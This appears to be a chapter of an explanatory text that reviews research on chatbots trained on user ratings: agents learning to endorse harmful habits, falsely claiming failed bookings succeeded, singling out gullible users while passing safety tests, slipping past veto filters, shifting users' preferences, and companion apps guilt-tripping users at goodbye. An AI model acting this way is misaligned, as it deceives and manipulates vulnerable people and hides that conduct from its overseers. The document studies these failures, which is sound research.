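Waiting to collect ratings is appealing because it can reverse the ranking. If the woman rates applause 70 tonight and 35 next month, while her rating for the mention of the bonus rises from 55 to 60, the mention of the bonus ends up ahead. No change to the user model could do that if the model predicts only how she feels tonight.

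Delayed ratings also have practical problems. If a month of other events raised the standard deviation of the ratings from 20 to 30 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 565 people per group instead of 250. Many people won't answer, and those who regret following the agent's advice may be the most likely to have stopped using it. It is also hard to tell which of the month's conversations influenced a rating.

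Simulated users could give "delayed" ratings immediately if the simulator also generated the events of the following month. This would cost little and might catch a consequence as obvious as the lost bonus. But the ratings would still be predictions, now of events as well as feelings, and developers would have to check them against what real people say a month later.

A mixture seems more practical. Developers could train mostly on the immediate score and collect delayed ratings from a small random sample of real users, mainly to find the kinds of reply that people like at first and regret later. Before asking for a delayed rating, they should tell the user anything relevant that the agent left out, such as the bonus. Otherwise the woman may give full marks to a reply that cost her money without her knowing.

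## Agents that influence or single out users

Suppose the user model is right about the woman who wants to resign, and the developers can penalize praise that costs her the bonus. The agent could still raise its score by changing her. Over an evening, it could convince her that she never cared about her career, so that the refusal would stop hurting. It could also treat her differently from other users, praising her plan and cautioning everyone else if it has noted that she trusts whatever it tells her.

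An agent flatters a user by telling her what she already wants to hear. It influences her by changing what she wants, believes or does, so that she is easier to please afterwards. It singles her out by giving her a worse reply because she shows signs of rewarding it. Influence and singling out can both happen without an error in the user model, and a more accurate model could make both easier by predicting more precisely what works on which users.

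### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained agents to earn good ratings from simulated users. They built four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as drugs, gambling or theft, and wants approval | To encourage the habit |
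| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication | To play down the risks, so that more users take the step |
| Political questions | Reveals a political leaning while asking for an opinion | To agree, however extreme the view |

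The reward comes from a user model that receives the conversation and predicts how the user would rate the latest reply from 1 to 10. The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in most settings and GPT-4o-mini for action advice. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. In therapy talk, the prompt also states what the user wants, such as for the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend.

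The training method is Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, the agent holds 160 conversations. The ten with the highest ratings count as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. KTO makes the agent's replies in the top ten more likely and those in the bottom ten less likely, and the next round starts with the updated agent.

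The starting agent, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had gone through safety training and behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained agent called it a great idea. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of an anti-rejection drug.

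Only some of these cases involve influence. The chef already wanted approval, so the agent's reply is an extreme case of sycophancy. The transplant patient was undecided, so the agent's reply could influence the decision. In the action-advice simulation, users who take the harmful step enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, so the agent gets more reward by changing what they do.

The habits also appeared in settings an agent had not been trained on. The agent trained only on action advice averaged 7.68 in booking assistance, up from 2.91 before training, because it consistently claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

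### Two users in a hundred

In those experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would rate an honest answer more highly. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user. *Gameable* users give high ratings when the agent approves of a harmful habit, and the rest give high ratings when it tells them not to indulge the habit. The agent also received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

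Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else. In one comparison, the agent answers the same message from Mateo, a restaurant owner ashamed of shouting at his staff and his wife, with two different sets of notes about him. It suggests exploring the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as receptive to feedback, but tells him to shout more often when they describe him as believing the chatbot is infallible.

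#### The incentive in numbers

These are the average ratings in therapy talk, from the paper's appendix. The last column weights them by 2% and 98%.

| Agent | Gameable users | Other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Consider an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart. If it switches from the replies in the first row to those in the second, it gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. Where *p* is the chance that a user is gameable, switching pays only if

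4.31 · *p* > 5.37 · (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to exceed 55%. With 2% of users gameable, the agent does better by staying careful with everyone.

Being rare protects gameable users only while the agent has poor clues about who they are. Suppose (the frequencies are invented) that a note about trusting the chatbot appears for 95% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among 10,000 users, 190 of the 200 gameable ones have the note, and so do 98 of the other 9,800. A user with the note then has a 66% chance (190 ÷ 288) of being gameable, and the agent gains about one point per conversation by indulging everyone who has it. If the note appeared for 5% of the others, the chance would fall to 28% and the agent would no longer gain by indulging them.

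An agent can identify gameable users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, notes said that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the agent learned to target the red group even faster. With no notes and identical opening messages, it could still tell users apart by how they answered its first reply, though it made more mistakes. In that setting, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others.

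*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a LessWrong post about the experiments, argues that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. If a service trained on a million conversations and 2% were gameable, the model would have 20,000 examples.

#### Why average checks missed it

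In the invented example, indulging the 288 users with the note raises the average rating over all 10,000 users by only 0.03 points. A developer who watched the average would notice nothing odd, and ordinary safety tests didn't help much either:

| Agent | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
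| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The agent that targeted vulnerable users scored slightly better (lower) than the original. The test prompts contain no notes about gullible users, and the agent behaves normally without such notes. A random sample of real conversations would be more useful, but a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including no gameable user.

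A commenter on the post suggested including the notes in the tests, and one of the researchers guessed that the scores would then look much worse. This approach would work for a clue the developers already suspected, but they would be less likely to think of testing users who like red.

### When vetoes backfire

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this made little difference to the harmful behavior, even when the safety data made up 75% of the examples. It did improve the safety scores (last row of the table), so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

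The other approach was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation before training and removed those it judged harmful. Three versions of the veto used a generic instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. A fourth used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none eliminated it.

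In therapy talk and political questions, the veto worked as intended and the remaining conversations were mostly harmless, yet the agent still became harmful. The post suggests that it extrapolated. If mild sympathy for a habit earns a 5 and slightly warmer sympathy earns a 6, the agent may learn that more indulgence is better and go beyond anything left in the training data. This hypothesis is worrying because, if correct, it means that deleting every harmful example isn't enough.

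In booking assistance, the veto model stopped the agent from claiming false bookings but missed subtler cases, although its instructions named hiding errors from the user as deception. The agent then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the agent agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. The agent was now influencing what the user wanted instead of telling a lie the user would have discovered at the door. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after each fix.

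Having the agent reason in writing before it replied rarely helped. In one test scenario, thousands of doctors are certain that the user will die if he takes methamphetamine. The agent advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. In most of the others, it reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion, for instance by deciding that the doctors were wrong. It had never been trained with written reasoning, so the ratings had not directly rewarded these justifications.

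### Whether simulated users settle anything

No real people took part in these experiments. The rating model's prompt specified what gameable users wanted, the booking tool always failed, and in action advice, harmful steps always felt good afterwards. The designers built these rewards in, so it is not very surprising that the agents found them.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only that a small minority of real users behave like the gameable ones. People do give thumbs up to validation, to advice whose downsides appear later, and to claims they can't check. The researchers also say that repeatedly deploying such agents on real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human annotators in lower-stakes tasks.

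The reply makes a convincing case that this can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it would. That depends on how many real users reward harmful replies and how clearly those users can be recognized, and both are set by hand in the simulation.

How harmfully an agent treats gameable users also depends on the agent and the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with GRPO. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, made half of the users gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

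In therapy talk, larger models targeted gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but in action advice and political questions they targeted such users more (+0.81 and +0.72). The agent's role partly explains the difference. When the researchers told the action-advice agent that it was a therapist, model size was no longer associated with more harm. The other part of the explanation is how the agent could tell that a user was vulnerable. In therapy talk the notes stated it, whereas in action advice the agent had to infer it from how much the user sought validation in their message, and larger models were better at exploiting that kind of hint.

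GRPO may also be safer here than KTO. GRPO compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if it was one of those five. KTO picked the extremes from 160 different users, where a rare harmful reply is more likely to appear. Safety training makes such replies rare. In therapy conversations, two models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

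Agents could also earn high ratings in harmless ways. In both advice settings, asking the user questions raised the rating. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that agents can earn the reward through harmful behavior but don't have to. Their rating model is a weak point because its estimates of user satisfaction agreed poorly with those of a second language model.

This is only partly reassuring for emotion rewards. RLVER's prompt asks the agent to cheer up a friend, which is closer to the friendly action-advice chatbot than to a therapist. Training also rewards the agent for picking up on hidden intentions, and it can use the same skill to recognize when flattery will increase its reward.

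### Rewards that the agent can change

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that what counts as a good result stays fixed. A *Markov decision process* consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change both the situation and θ:

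probability of (next situation, next θ), given (situation, θ, action)

They say an agent *influences* the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence the person if every policy that is optimal under it does so.

A developer then has to choose which θ to use to evaluate each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can spend five turns on one of two things. It can help the woman prepare for the next round of promotions, which she would rate at +20 per turn throughout. Or it can persuade her that her career never mattered. She would now rate that at −50 per turn, but the persuasion works after one turn, and from then on she rates it at +60.

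| Who judges each turn | Helping her prepare | Changing her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial self (θ at the start) | 100 | −250 |
| Her self at that moment (current θ) | 100 | −50 + 4 · 60 = 190 |
| Her final self (θ at the end) | 100 | 300 |

An agent that maximizes **current preferences** can accept a bad rating now in return for a user who is easier to please later. The objective still looks fair, because the person living through each moment judges it. In this example, the gain outweighs the loss from the third turn. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average in the long run, influence becomes optimal once the agent plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this objective.

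Rewarding an agent according to the user's **final preferences** is appealing because people often understand their interests better later. But this objective ignores the user's earlier objections, so the agent can earn reward by changing the user's mind, even in a one-turn conversation. Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF near this objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

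**Initial preferences** give the answer most people would want in the table, but they can lock a user into what he wanted at the start. If he starts therapy endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the agent will keep encouraging it, even if he would have come to question it. Initial preferences also don't rule out influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to hate it.

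Planning only one step ahead prevents slow persuasion but not quick tricks such as clickbait, which reduce users' trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person would prefer to having no agent, and often the only such policy is to do nothing.

The mathematics can't decide which self is right. If the woman's ambition had been making her ill, the same numbers could describe good therapy.

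#### A reward for emotional change

A reward for the change in an emotion score subtracts the user's initial score, so it accounts for how she felt at the start but not for what she wanted. Suppose she starts at 40 and would end at 55 after help with preparing, or at 75 after losing interest in her career. The rewards are +15 and +35. Because the starting score is the same, only the final score determines which outcome earns more, and it comes from the user as the conversation has changed her. The reward is therefore closest to final preferences, the objective that restricts influence least. Splitting it into changes per turn leaves the total the same.

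How much an agent can learn to influence users during training depends on whether the simulated user can change. SAGE's users keep the same hidden intention throughout, so an agent gains little by trying to change what they want. In MindFlow, replies can change the user's appraisal and plans, so an agent that persuaded the woman that her career was unimportant might gain on both the emotional and the cognitive score. MindFlow's more realistic simulator therefore also gives the agent more room to influence the user. But tests with a fixed user can't show how the agent would change a real person.

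### Dependence on companion chatbots

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the farewell used emotional pressure, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or a refusal to let the user leave. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

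The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered each person with one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 |
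| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained why people stayed after the last reply, and anger led them to send more messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In 75% of the conversations where the person wrote back, they said again that they wanted to leave.

If developers rewarded the number of turns, as XiaoIce's did, training would favor all of these tactics over a polite farewell. An accurate emotion score might penalize grabbing the user's arm, which annoyed people, but could still reward the more charming tactics.

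Users in longer relationships with AI companions can also develop a sense of duty. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) felt responsible for their companions' feelings, and one said her companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which covers teenagers' overreliance on companions, one user describes giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack when the site was down.

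Kindness may also contribute to dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who voiced dependence after confiding their problems and receiving support. A user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) enjoyed having someone there at all hours and "getting complimented endlessly". Emotion rewards reinforce this kind of warmth. But these accounts come from people who were already struggling, and loneliness could have caused both the confiding and the dependence.

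An emotion reward that covers a single conversation doesn't reward the agent for bringing the user back the next day, so any dependence that resulted would be a side effect. A reward for engagement or return visits would directly reinforce behavior that makes users dependent.

The link between reward training and targeted manipulation has been shown only in simulation, and in real companion apps it is only suspected. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize user feedback. They name Chai, whose developers have described training for engagement, and say that its chatbot's behavior could have resulted from that training. De Freitas and colleagues point to business incentives, but they didn't examine how any of the apps were trained. Their figures also don't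 clearly support the link, since Chai used pressure in 13.5% of farewells, the lowest rate of the five companion apps, while PolyBuzz reached 59%.
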